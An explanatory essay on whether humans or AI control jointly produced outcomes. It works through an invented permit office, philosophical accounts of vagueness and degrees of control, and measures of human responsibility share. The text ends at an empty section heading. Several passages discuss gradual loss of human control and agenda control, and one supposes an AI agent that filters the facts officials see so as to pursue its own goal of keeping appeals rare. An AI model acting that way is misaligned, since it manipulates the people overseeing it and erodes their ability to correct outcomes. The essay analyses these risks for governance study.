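# Is There Always a Fact About Whether People or AI Control a Joint Outcome?

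## What does it mean to ask who controls an outcome that people and AI produce together?

People now do much of their work with AI systems. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has already marked suspicious spots, or a civil servant may decide an application that a program has summarised and scored. An observer may want to know whether the people or the AI controlled the result. Researchers in AI governance ask this about single decisions and about whole economies and states, where some fear that people could lose control gradually.

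The question of who controls an outcome that people and AI produce together may not always have an answer, however closely anyone looks. Philosophers of language have long studied words such as "heap" and "bald", which leave some cases open even to someone who has counted every grain or hair, and "control" may be such a word. Control may also be a matter of degree, or people who ask about it may mean different things by it. Telling these possibilities apart requires a definition of control and a case whose facts nobody disputes.

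### Control and joint outcomes

Military writers use "control" to mean authority over subordinates, while engineers use it to mean adjusting an input so that an output behaves as desired. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition meant to fit a government or a schoolteacher as well as a power plant.

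Under these conditions, nobody controls anything by resolving to travel faster than light, because the goal is not attainable. Someone who wins a fair lottery did not control the draw, because winning was possible but they could not reliably bring it about. Chin and colleagues add that the goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, which would come anyway. Setting the goal matters as much as reaching it. For example, a thermostat holds an office at 20 degrees, but a person chose that temperature.

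Chin and colleagues are willing to say that an AI system can set goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious. Someone who rejects this view will never say that an AI controls anything, but can still hold that AI takes control away from people.

Under this definition, control is an ability, so a record of past decisions is only evidence about who has it. An official who approved every recommendation for a year may have been unable to reject them, or may have been able to reject them but agreed each time.

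A joint outcome is a result that neither the people nor the AI systems involved would have produced alone in the same form. A letter that a person and a language model took turns drafting is almost always a joint outcome, but a letter does not become one just because a spelling checker found no errors in it.

### The permit office

Imagine an office that decides applications for building permits. An AI system reads each file, selects the facts that the official will see, and recommends "grant" or "refuse". It recommends "grant" in half the cases. The official has the final say, and follows the recommendation in 90% of cases of either kind. For 100 applications the results are:

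| | Official grants | Official refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends "grant" | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| AI recommends "refuse" | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The invented case stipulates two more facts. Without the official, the office would issue the AI's recommendations unchanged, and 10 of the 100 results would differ, the ones where the official overrode the AI. Without the AI, the official would work alone from the full files, and 40 results would differ. A real office's records would not show that second number, and finding it would require having officials decide the same files unaided. The case includes it so that people who disagree about who has control here cannot attribute their disagreement to missing facts.

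The official overrode the AI only 10 times, so at least 30 of the 40 changed results are among the 90 cases where the two agreed. In those cases the official accepted a recommendation that he or she would have decided against after reading the whole file alone. The figures would be the same whether the AI picked out something a tired reader would have missed or left out the fact that mattered.

The 100 results together are a joint outcome, because neither the AI nor the official alone would have produced that set. Most of the individual results are not joint outcomes if only the yes-or-no decision counts, because the AI alone would have made the same decision on 90 of the permits and the official alone on 60.

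Governments are moving towards arrangements roughly like this. In June 2026 the British government unveiled two AI tools to speed up planning applications in England (Eichler, *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*, 2026). New South Wales wants a system that will assess development applications against key criteria, though Council Magazine's *AI to support development approvals* reports that a person must still make the final decision. In the United States, an official named Domenech said the administration is not using AI to replace the people who authorize permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting*.

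These assurances concern the last step, but the problem may arise earlier. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an operator can keep responsibility for the final decision while the system shifts the operator's attention and confidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a human overseer needs: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. On that account, control is a property of the whole arrangement, and an office does not secure it just by including a person in the process.

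In the permit office, the official's control is weakest where the AI selects the facts. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes a similar problem, agenda control, in which an AI system shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux adds that this would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options they never saw. The permit official always has both options, but the AI filters the reasons for choosing one or the other, and the official could find this just as hard to notice.

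### Both may control, and so may neither

A common picture puts human control on a single line, where more control for the machine means less for the person. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) describes a spectrum from full human control to full AI autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a well-known version in 1978, with ten levels of automation. At level 4 the computer suggests one alternative, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, so the permit office would fall around these levels.

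Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejected the trade-off between automation and human control and put them on separate scales. Both can be high. A lift does all the moving, yet its passengers think of themselves as operating it, and a surgical robot lets a surgeon make finer cuts than an unaided hand could. Both can also be low, as with mousetraps and land mines. These examples show that a machine can do more without people controlling less, but not that people and a machine can control something at the same time, because a lift sets no goals.

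Chin and colleagues' example of a delivery company is more helpful for that. The company sets and achieves the goal of getting parcels out on time, while each driver sets and achieves goals about driving the truck, and neither has to give up its goals for the other's. The same could happen in the permit office. Suppose the official wants no houses on the flood plain and reliably gets that. Suppose also that the AI system works as an agent, has adopted the goal of keeping appeals rare, and reliably achieves it by its choice of facts. Then both control something about the same 100 permits.

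Cases where neither party controls the outcome are, if anything, easier to find. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until a single book cost more than $23 million, which made sales impossible. That price doesn't seem to have served anyone's goal. In the permit office, the official's overrides and the AI's selections might together put so many new houses on one street that the sewer overflows, even though neither had any goal for the street or any way to steer what happened there.

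*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as something that no single agent or event causes. This is compatible with nobody being in control but doesn't imply it, since a group can control an outcome that no single member controls. Chin and colleagues say explicitly that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence.

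People and the AI may both control an outcome, or neither may, so proving that one did or did not control it doesn't settle whether the other did.

### Five situations in which it is unclear who controls

Sometimes people can't tell who controlled an outcome simply because they don't know the relevant facts. Suppose the permit office deleted its logs, and nobody knows how often the official overrode the AI or what the AI left out. An answer may well exist, and an auditor who recovered the logs might find it.

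In another office the logs are complete, and the official gets the full file along with the recommendation and has twice as much time. This official has more control over the permits than the first one, though the AI still has some influence and perhaps some control of its own. Because people and AI share control in degrees here, people might hesitate if asked whether the official "controls" the permits. They would be unsure how to turn an amount into a yes or a no, even though the amount itself could be quite definite.

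We can imagine a long row of offices in which each official sees slightly less of the file than the one before, from the whole file in the first office to a single sentence in the last. The first official clearly controls the permits, and the last clearly does not. Somewhere between them is a borderline case, an office where "the official controls the permits" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who has read every log.

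The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. If a mother can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, but can settle it by calculating his body mass index, he is a borderline case only relative to looking. In an absolute borderline case, no possible method of inquiry would settle the matter. The traditional explanation is that the question is indeterminate, meaning that it has no answer, rather than one that nobody knows. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, reply that a sharp boundary exists even here, but that people can't locate it. On either view, people can mistake a question that inquiry could settle for one that it couldn't. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins may sound unanswerable.

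The original permit office raises a different problem. All its figures are known, but two tests of control give conflicting results. If control belongs to whoever has the final say, the official controls the permits. If it belongs to whoever made more difference to the results, the AI does, by 40 to 10. Neither case is borderline, since the official clearly has the final say and 40 is well above 10.

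Lastly, the question of whether people control the outcome may be incomplete. The head of the office wanted the backlog gone by spring, and it is gone. The official wanted to protect old trees, but the AI's selections include no mention of trees, and the builders have cut down many of them. So the head controls the backlog, but the official doesn't control what happens to the trees. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that the same person can control one goal and not another. Anyone asking the question can complete it by specifying which people they mean, and control of what.

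A complete question about control, such as "does this official control which houses get built?", may still have borderline cases. Clarifying an ambiguous word can leave borderline cases too. A speaker who says "child" can explain that he meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but he cannot make the word mean "under eighteen" just by intending it, and young people of a certain age remain borderline.

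A real office can be in several of these situations at once. When it is, searching for lost logs is of little use until someone specifies whose control they are asking about, and over what.

### Why degree and vagueness differ

The second office is a different case from the row of offices, because control can come in degrees without being vague. Temperature comes in degrees, yet a reading of 31.4 is precise. The word "hot" is vague because, as Mahtani (2018) notes in *Vagueness*, no precise temperature marks where hot begins.

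Linguists find the same split in ordinary adjectives. Kennedy observes in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that "tall" is vague but "taller than" is not. If two people differ in height by half a centimetre, one is taller, though nobody would call one tall and the other not. Some graded adjectives even allow a precise cutoff. One rod can be straighter than another, yet "straight" can mean perfectly straight, in which case a rod with even the smallest bend is not straight.

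Vagueness can also occur where there is no obvious scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the riddle of a two-headed man who has had one head cut off. No measurement would help us decide whether he has been decapitated.

Evidence that one official has more control than another does not show that "in control" lacks a boundary, nor does a borderline case show that control comes in degrees. Kennedy cautions that the clear contrast between "tall" and "taller" holds for words that depend on a single dimension, but is less certain for words such as "clever" and "good", which depend on several. Control also seems to depend on several. One official may have the full file but two minutes to read it, while another has a short summary and the whole afternoon, and it is not obvious that either has more control.

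## Does control itself come in degrees?

A learner driver on an empty road has some control of the car, and an experienced driver has more. People commonly talk this way, which suggests that control comes in degrees, but it doesn't explain what the experienced driver has more of. That question is easier to answer for a single agent, before anyone tries to divide control between an official and an AI system.

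### Control as a success rate

Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, distinguishes exercising control on one occasion from possessing it as a standing ability. Both involve an intention, whose content is a plan. A basketball player who intends to make a shot plans to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and score. She exercises control to the degree that her behaviour matches her plan. Suppose she wants the ball to drop through without touching the rim. If it clips the rim and falls in, she has exercised a good deal of control. If it falls an inch shorter and bounces out, she has exercised less, and if it misses everything, she has exercised even less.

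A result can also match an intention closely by luck. Shepherd's example is Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and hits one, but does not control where the ball goes. To exclude such cases, Shepherd requires that the result lie within the agent's normal range and come about by the causal route that normally produces the agent's successes. How much control Frankie exercised depends on what he would do with other pitches, so nobody can judge it from that one swing.

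To find out how much control Frankie has, we hold his intention fixed and imagine the ball arriving a little faster or lower, or Frankie being a little more tired. His degree of control is the share of these circumstances in which he succeeds, provided the set of circumstances is large and well chosen. Another of Shepherd's characters, Bill, aims at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within an inch of it 46 times, and comes within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw has to be to count as a success.

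We can treat the permit official the same way. Suppose the official intends to keep new houses off the flood plain, and plans to check each site against the flood map, read the drainage report, and refuse the application if the site floods. Out of 100 applications for sites that flood, the official refuses 95. An auditor could estimate this refusal rate by slipping test applications into the queue.

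Small differences in results may not reflect any difference in control. Someone who makes half of his free throws may make one and miss the next because of noise, and Shepherd denies that the shooter exercised more control over the one that went in. Shepherd therefore says that a range describes the control someone exercised more accurately than a single number.

### The figure depends on the circumstances

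Nic, another of Shepherd's players, makes 91% of his free throws but tends to miss when the game depends on them. Shepherd calls an agent's success rate "hot" control when fears or desires pull against the intention, and "cold" control when they don't. He also distinguishes narrow control, the success rate when only the agent's own condition varies, from wide control, the success rate when the surroundings vary too. An amateur darts player may do well only in his own pub with his own darts, while a professional does well almost everywhere.

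The official who refuses 95 of 100 flood-plain applications on a quiet morning might refuse only 70 when a friend's firm has applied or forty files are still waiting at five o'clock. The number also depends on the official's surroundings, and might fall to 40 if the AI system leaves the flood map out of the file.

The AI may not belong to the surroundings, though. Shepherd finds it plausible to count an agent's tools as part of the agent's physical constitution. If the AI is such a tool, its omissions are failures in part of the official, so they lower the official's narrow control. If it is part of the surroundings, narrow control holds its selections fixed, and the figure of 95 stands. So we may need to decide whether the AI is part of the official before we can say how much control the official has.

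Shepherd accepts that people say things like "Bill has more control tonight than he did last Tuesday", but doubts that such talk refers to anything precise. The speaker is usually assuming normal conditions. On this account, an agent has many degrees of control, one for each standard of success and each set of circumstances, but no precise total.

### Effectiveness, fineness and extent

In *Control*, Kearns holds that an agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if the agent's wishes or intentions cause it in the right way and make it probable to degree N. This differs from Shepherd's account when the agent doesn't get the intended outcome. If the official refuses permission for a house and the builder wins it on appeal, the official did not control the outcome on Kearns's definition, because the state of affairs the official wanted never came about. Shepherd could still say that the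 official possessed a high degree of control over such outcomes and was unlucky this time.

Kearns also uses a tightrope walker to illustrate three ways in which control over an object can vary. The walker's control is effective because he reliably does what he intends. It is fine because he can make very small movements, and extensive because he controls many states of affairs concerning his body and the rope.

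The permit official's effectiveness is the 95 refusals out of 100. Fineness depends on what the official can do with an application. An official who can only grant or refuse it has coarse control over a building, while one who can require the builder to move a wall two metres away from an oak has much finer control. Extent depends on how many features of the buildings the official can determine, such as their height, drainage and number of parking spaces.

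An office could easily raise one of these while lowering another. Suppose it gives the official a form with twenty conditions to choose from, but no extra time. The official now has finer control but may start to miss flood-plain sites. Kearns leaves open how to measure degrees of control and whether there are other kinds. The ability to correct a mistake after the permit has gone out might be another kind.

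### Four requirements for being in control

Neither of these accounts explains much about what gives an agent its success rate. Chin and colleagues address this for organisations as well as individuals. They distinguish the entity, which sets a goal, from the system it uses to reach the goal. The two can overlap, since a teacher who sets goals for a class is also part of the system for achieving them. In the permit office, the official is an entity, and the system includes the AI, the files and the official's own reading. Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control.

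The entity must be able to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can keep most of the holiday by changing the route or booking a later flight, but may lose all of it by insisting on the original route. In the permit office, the official might need to refuse different applications after a new flood map comes out. If the AI selects facts by last year's criteria and nobody can change those criteria, the official has lost some of the ability to reset goals.

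The system also needs a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to see what changed. The official senses by reading the files and intervenes by signing. Many offices would probably fail at the last step, because an official who never hears which houses flooded can't notice that a rule is mistaken.

Capacity is the third requirement. Chin and colleagues take it from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a system needs enough possible responses to counteract the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. They add that a system may be able to do more than it will do, as when someone has set the heater never to run at full power. An official with the legal right to overrule the AI may likewise hold back if each override requires a three-page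 justification.

Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. A delivery driver who steals the parcels controls the truck, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. Similarly, an AI system that selects facts to keep appeals rare could undermine the official's aim for the flood plain. Strict rules can help prevent this, but they often make the parts less able to respond to surprises.

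All four can fail partially. A parliament deadlocked over one bill can still set goals on other issues, and a drunk person sets goals, but bad ones. Chin and colleagues say that the difference between partly and completely losing the ability to set goals can be a matter of degree.

Shepherd may disagree with Chin and colleagues about an official whose AI system already recommends refusal for every site that floods. The official reads each file carefully and refuses too. On Shepherd's account, this official could have a high degree of control, since the official's intention helps cause each refusal. But the office would have refused the same sites if the official had stayed at home, so Chin and colleagues would call the result a foregone conclusion, which nobody controls. Judging someone's control by their success rate alone can therefore overstate it.

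### What "not binary" means

Chin and colleagues say that control is not binary, mainly because it is relative to who has it and at what level. That alone doesn't show that control comes in degrees, because once both are specified, the answer could still be yes or no. They even write control as a function that takes a goal and a system and returns "yes" or "no".

For Chin and colleagues, "yes" here means that the entity has a reasonable chance of attaining the goal and has a system with a high chance of succeeding. How high depends on the context. Engineers, for example, might require a machine to work 95% of the time. So the yes-or-no answer depends on a quantity that comes in degrees, much like Shepherd's success rate.

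Losses at a lower level can also add up. If one truck crashes, a delivery company can send another and still control its deliveries. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company has effectively lost control of its deliveries. The company's control presumably declines by degrees as more trucks stop.

Courts overwhelmed by fake evidence are one case in which people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Losing skills through reliance on AI can be another. Chin and colleagues describe trials in which people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The trials measured skill at fractions, not control, and losing a skill may do no harm if the assistant is reliable and people seldom need to work without it. But a permit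 official's power to overrule the AI is of little use without the skill to spot a bad recommendation. If years of agreeing with the AI wear that skill away, the official has less control over the permits, even if the AI has no goals of its own.

Many people can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. If every permit office in a country relied on the same model and it failed, all of them would lose some control on the same day without the model gaining any.

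### Two officials who may be incomparable

Suppose two officials differ in the following way:

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | refuses 95 of 100 flood-plain sites | refuses 80 of 100 |
| Fineness | can only grant or refuse | can also attach detailed conditions |
| Extent | flood risk only | flood risk, trees, height and parking |

Someone who was ahead in every row would clearly have more control. Here A is ahead in one row and B in two, but that doesn't show that B has more control, since the rows may not matter equally.

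D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call words of this kind multidimensional and discuss how to combine their dimensions. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of "democratic". How democratic a country is depends on whether it holds elections and on its turnout, civil liberties and judicial independence. Any single verdict on A and B would likewise need some way of combining the dimensions of control.

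If A and B had exactly equal control, any small gain for A would give A more control than B. Suppose A improves and now refuses 96 flood-plain sites. It still isn't obvious that A has more control than B, which suggests that they weren't exactly equal before. If neither had more control and they weren't equal either, they were incomparable.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, would reject this conclusion. They argue that all comparative expressions in natural language obey a principle they call Comparability. Roughly, if two things can be compared for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. They acknowledge that philosophers have widely rejected the principle, especially in ethics. Someone who accepts it can say that one official does have at least as much control as the other, and that people hesitate to say which because how much each dimension counts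 is either vague or unknown to them.

The example of the two officials doesn't settle this dispute, because both sides can explain the hesitation. If A and B are incomparable, no single scale can rank everyone, but control can still come in degrees. A has more control at 96 refusals than at 95, if nothing else changes, and many other pairs of officials are easy to rank. An official and an AI system may be even harder to rank than A and B, since they probably differ in more ways than two people doing the same job.

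### Does "in control" mark a threshold?

Someone could accept all these scales and still say that being in control is all or nothing. A glass can hold more or less water, but it is either full or it isn't. Likewise, people say that a driver lost control on a bend, not that the driver's control decreased.

In some real cases, damage comes in degrees but control is lost at a threshold. According to Chin and colleagues, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments and would probably have sailed on to New York, but the iceberg ruptured five, and the crew lost control of the ship.

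However, a graded scale can have a threshold. People call some glasses full, but they also call glasses half full and say that one is fuller than another. Similarly, "in control" could apply only to the upper part of a scale, while "more control" and "less control" compare positions anywhere on it. The objection would then be right about the phrase "in control", but it wouldn't show that control itself is all or nothing.

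A glass can be completely full, but Chin and colleagues argue that nobody can have absolute control, so the comparison with "full" is imperfect. No goal is certain to be achieved, any control loop can fail, no system can counteract every possible disturbance, and anyone who works through other people gives them some control. If "in control" meant having absolute control, nobody would ever be in control of anything.

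The threshold must therefore be a lower success rate, one that is high enough for the purpose. Refusing 95 of 100 flood-plain applications may be enough if they are for garden sheds, but not if they are for nursing homes. Similarly, Shepherd says that some degree of match between plan and behaviour is enough for acting intentionally, although the dividing line is vague for many kinds of action.

The design of the Titanic's hull put the threshold at a particular compartment. The permit office may have nothing comparable. Along the row of offices, as officials see less and less of the file, refusals might fall gradually from 95 to 5, and nobody could tell from the figures alone where "in control" stops applying.

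## How can the human share be measured?

A success rate does not show how much the official and the AI each contributed to a result. Researchers have tried to measure the human share by asking how well the AI's output predicts the decision, how much would have to change before one party's act became decisive, or which groups can settle a choice. Most of them write about "causal responsibility", meaning someone's actual contribution to an outcome, or about "agency", which leaves open how well their numbers measure control.

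### The information share

Someone who sees only the AI's recommendations in the permit office can guess most of the official's decisions, but not all of them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, treat the part that remains unpredictable as the human contribution:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome and Y is the AI's output. The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and H(Z|Y) measures the uncertainty that remains once the AI's output is known.

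Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. To calculate entropy, we average the surprises of all possible results, weighting each by its probability. The surprise of a result with probability p is log₂(1/p), so a result with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with a probability of 0.9 has 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 has 3.32 bits.

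The official grants half of the applications, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the official follows it with probability 0.9, so H(Z\|Y) is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The human share is therefore 0.47. If the AI still recommends "grant" half the time and the official overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often, other rates of agreement give these shares:

| Official follows the AI in | Human share |
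|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 1 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The official overrode the AI on only 10 of the 100 applications, so a share of 0.47 does not mean that the official decided 47 of them. The share is higher than 0.10 because someone who knew all the recommendations still couldn't tell which 10 the official overrode.

The figure of 0.47 is also an upper limit, because this calculation used only the AI's recommendation. Douer and Meyer's general formula covers everything the AI does, including what information it gathers and how it analyses it. Suppose the official overrode the AI in exactly those files where the facts the AI selected included a complaint from a neighbour. Someone who knew the selected facts could then predict every decision, and the human share would be zero.

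The formula also assumes that the official's habits are stable and that the record is long enough to be representative. If the official follows the AI in 80% of cases in the morning and in all cases in the afternoon, pooling the records gives a human share of 0.47, but measuring each half-day separately gives an average of 0.36. Douer and Meyer designed the measure to predict the average human contribution in a planned system. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they apply the same formula to records of past decisions and suggest limiting it to periods when behaviour was stable.

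### Why a person with the final say can have a small share

Douer and Meyer demonstrate their measure on a model of a weapon system. The system detects objects and classifies each one as a target or as something that only resembles one. One object in five is a target. The human operator and the automated module each observe a different property of the object, such as its appearance or its electromagnetic signature, and neither property is enough to identify the object with certainty. The operator combines the module's classification with their own observation and decides whether to attack. They can attack an object that the module classified as a non-target, or hold fire on one that it classified as a target.

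The human share depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how well the operator and the module can each tell targets from other objects. When the module is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the human share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. If their sensitivities are equal, the share is between 40% and 60% when both are high, and between 60% and 80% when both are low, because the module is then too unreliable to add much to what the operator sees.

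Douer and Meyer assume an operator who knows how good the module is and makes the best possible use of both sources of information. Such an operator should usually defer to a much better module, so the small human share results from good judgement. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. They also find that the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it, although their model leaves out human reaction time.

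The operator's share rises if the operator and the module's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. If the module is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10% when they weigh mistakes similarly, but between 40% and 50% when one of them demands more than ten times as much evidence as the other before attacking. Similarly, a permit official who cares much more about old trees than the AI's designers did has reason to overrule the AI more often, even if the AI is better at reading files.

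*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case with an even lower human share. At an Israeli cheese factory, an alert signals that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. If the alert is false, cleaning ruins the milk. The operator can climb a ladder and check, but this takes 15 minutes and delays production. The sensors are so reliable that even when the operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty more than 99.7% of the time. Checking then loses about 748 shekels on average, while cleaning without checking loses about 11. The operator does best by always following the alert, so the human share is zero, though some of the operator's colleagues judged it very differently.

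That operator could still have climbed the ladder. Control is an ability, so someone who can reject the AI's output but has good reason not to may have more control than a score of zero would indicate. An operator would also score zero if the factory had forbidden checking. The information share measures how much a person's decisions depart from the AI's output in practice, and does not distinguish someone who chooses to follow that output from someone who has to.

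### Counting noise as control

Suppose the permit official stops reading the files and rolls a ten-sided die for each one, overruling the AI whenever the die shows a one. On average, this produces the same table of decisions as before, so the official's share is still 0.47. An official who ignores the AI and decides by coin toss scores 1, the maximum. Neither official reliably achieves any goal for the permits, so neither controls them in the sense defined at the start.

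In the weapon model, the operator departs from the module's advice only because of something they observed, so the unpredictable part reflects human knowledge. But the formula does not test for this, so an auditor who applied it to a real office's records would count tiredness, carelessness and clerical errors as human contributions.

The score can also understate the human share. An official who reverses every recommendation scores zero because the AI's output perfectly predicts the decisions, even though all 100 results would be different without the official. An official who refuses every application has no score, because the outcome is certain and the formula divides zero by zero.

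A further problem is that an official can agree with the AI without being influenced by it. An official who reads the full file, never sees the recommendation, and agrees with the AI 90% of the time because both notice the same things would also score 0.47. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "informational overlap" for how far an AI's information repeats what a person already knows. The information share credits all such overlap to the AI. In the permit office, the stipulation is that 40 results would change without the AI, but the formula does not use that number, so the share would be 0.47 even if removing the AI changed nothing.

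The share also depends on what counts as the outcome. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal AI agents do. A permit official who overrode the AI once in 10,000 files would have a share of about 0.0015. But Pistillo and colleagues also report that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. The human share measured over those decisions could be much higher.

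### Separating knowledge from noise

We can tell the careful official from the one with the die by checking which recommendations they overrule. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 applications. If the careful official's 10 overrides all correct mistakes, 90 decisions are right. The official with the die would overturn about 8 good recommendations and 2 bad ones, leaving about 74 right. Both officials have a share of 0.47, but only the careful one improves on the AI's 80.

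*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that research on organisations has settled on two indicators of the human share: the override rate (the proportion of recommendations that people reverse) and override accuracy. In the example, both officials have an override rate of 10%, but override accuracy is 100% for the careful official and about 20% for the one who uses a die. Calculating either indicator means linking what a person did to what the AI had recommended, and *Adoption Telemetry* notes that many working systems do not record this link.

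*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of the information in a person's or an AI's decisions, which is roughly how much someone who had to choose correctly would gain from seeing them. In one task, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible gain and unaided human decisions about 15%. The decisions of people who had seen the AI's predictions provided only about 30%, so these people had apparently failed to use much of the information in those predictions. On this measure, an official who decides by coin toss would contribute nothing, because the coin carries no information about which applications deserve a permit.

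These measures need a right answer to compare decisions with. An auditor can establish whether a site floods, but the right answer is much less clear when the official must decide whether a tall house would spoil a street. Accuracy is also not the same as control, since an official might reliably pursue a bad goal.

Single decisions need a different measure, because they can't be used to work out how often the official would have decided otherwise. Douer and Meyer (2023) compare three estimates of how likely something is: one based only on the system's output, one based only on what the person observed, and one that combines both. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger the human share. In their example, an alert system's output implies a 72% chance that a signal is real, while the person's own observation implies 1%. Combining them correctly gives 8%, and Douer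 and Meyer calculate a human share of 79%.

In the permit office case, the result would depend on where the official got the information. If the official visited the site and saw standing water, that observation is the official's own. If the official saw the water in a photograph that the AI chose to include in the file, the observation arguably belongs partly to the AI, and it isn't obvious how to divide it.

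Douer and Meyer add a second score for how reasonable the person's action was, given everything the person knew. In the example, the person ignores the alert and the signal turns out to be real, but the action still scores 1 because an 8% chance did not justify a different choice. This score helps with noise, because actions chosen by rolling a die will often score close to zero. But it depends on the units we use for costs and benefits. In one of their cases, an option that is slightly worse than the best one scores 78%. If we multiplied all the payoffs by ten, which changes nothing about the choice, the same option would score about 9%.

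### Counting the changes that would make an act decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a problem about voting. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have done so, and yet it seems wrong to conclude that nobody's vote contributed to the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore define someone's degree of responsibility as

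1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person's act decisive. In the 6–5 election N is zero, so each supporter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each supporter scores 1/6. Anyone whose act did not help cause the result scores 0.

Suppose the permit office adopts a two-key rule and grants a permit only if the official and the AI both approve:

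| Official | AI | Result | Official's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | granted | 1 | 1 |
| refuses | approves | refused | 1 | 0 |
| approves | refuses | refused | 0 | 1 |
| refuses | refuses | refused | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If only the official refuses, the official's approval would have been enough to grant the permit, so the official scores 1. If both refuse, either one's approval would have made a difference only if the other had also approved. Because that requires one other change, each scores 1/2. If both approve, each scores 1, since either could have blocked the permit. These two scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a single total.

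*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines responsibility as diffused when more than one agent is responsible for an outcome. It proves that two agents deciding together can avoid this only by making one of them a dictator, and that larger groups must in effect elect one.

Under the original rule, where the official has the final say, the scores depend on which alternative we imagine. If we imagine the official signing the opposite decision, the official scores 1 for all 100 results. If we imagine the official being absent and the office issuing the AI's recommendations, the official scores 1 for only the 10 overrides and at most 1/2 for each of the other 90. If we imagine the AI being absent, the AI scores 1 for each of the 40 results that would have changed and at most 1/2 for each of the other 60.

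The score also depends on the choice of model. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that only records who threw, each scores 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0, and Suzy scores either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may imagine Billy's perfectly accurate throw missing. An auditor scoring the permit office has to make similar decisions about what to include, such as whether to treat the official's private opinion of a file as something that could have been different.

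Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to a single past event when all the relevant facts are known. For people who act under uncertainty, they define a separate degree of blame, the responsibility a person should have expected to bear. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. That marksman bears full responsibility for the prisoner's death and the others bear none, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Under the two-key rule, suppose the official refuses an application before the AI has judged it, and expects the AI to refuse half of such applications. The official's degree of blame for the refusal is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2, or 3/4.

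Douer and Meyer object that 1/(N+1) is of limited use for designing systems, because it applies to known actions and ignores probabilities. The measure also has the noise problem, since an official who signs decisions at random still scores 1 whenever signing the other way would have changed the result. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave intentions out, which makes sense for measuring what caused something, but control requires a goal.

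### Blame for introducing the AI

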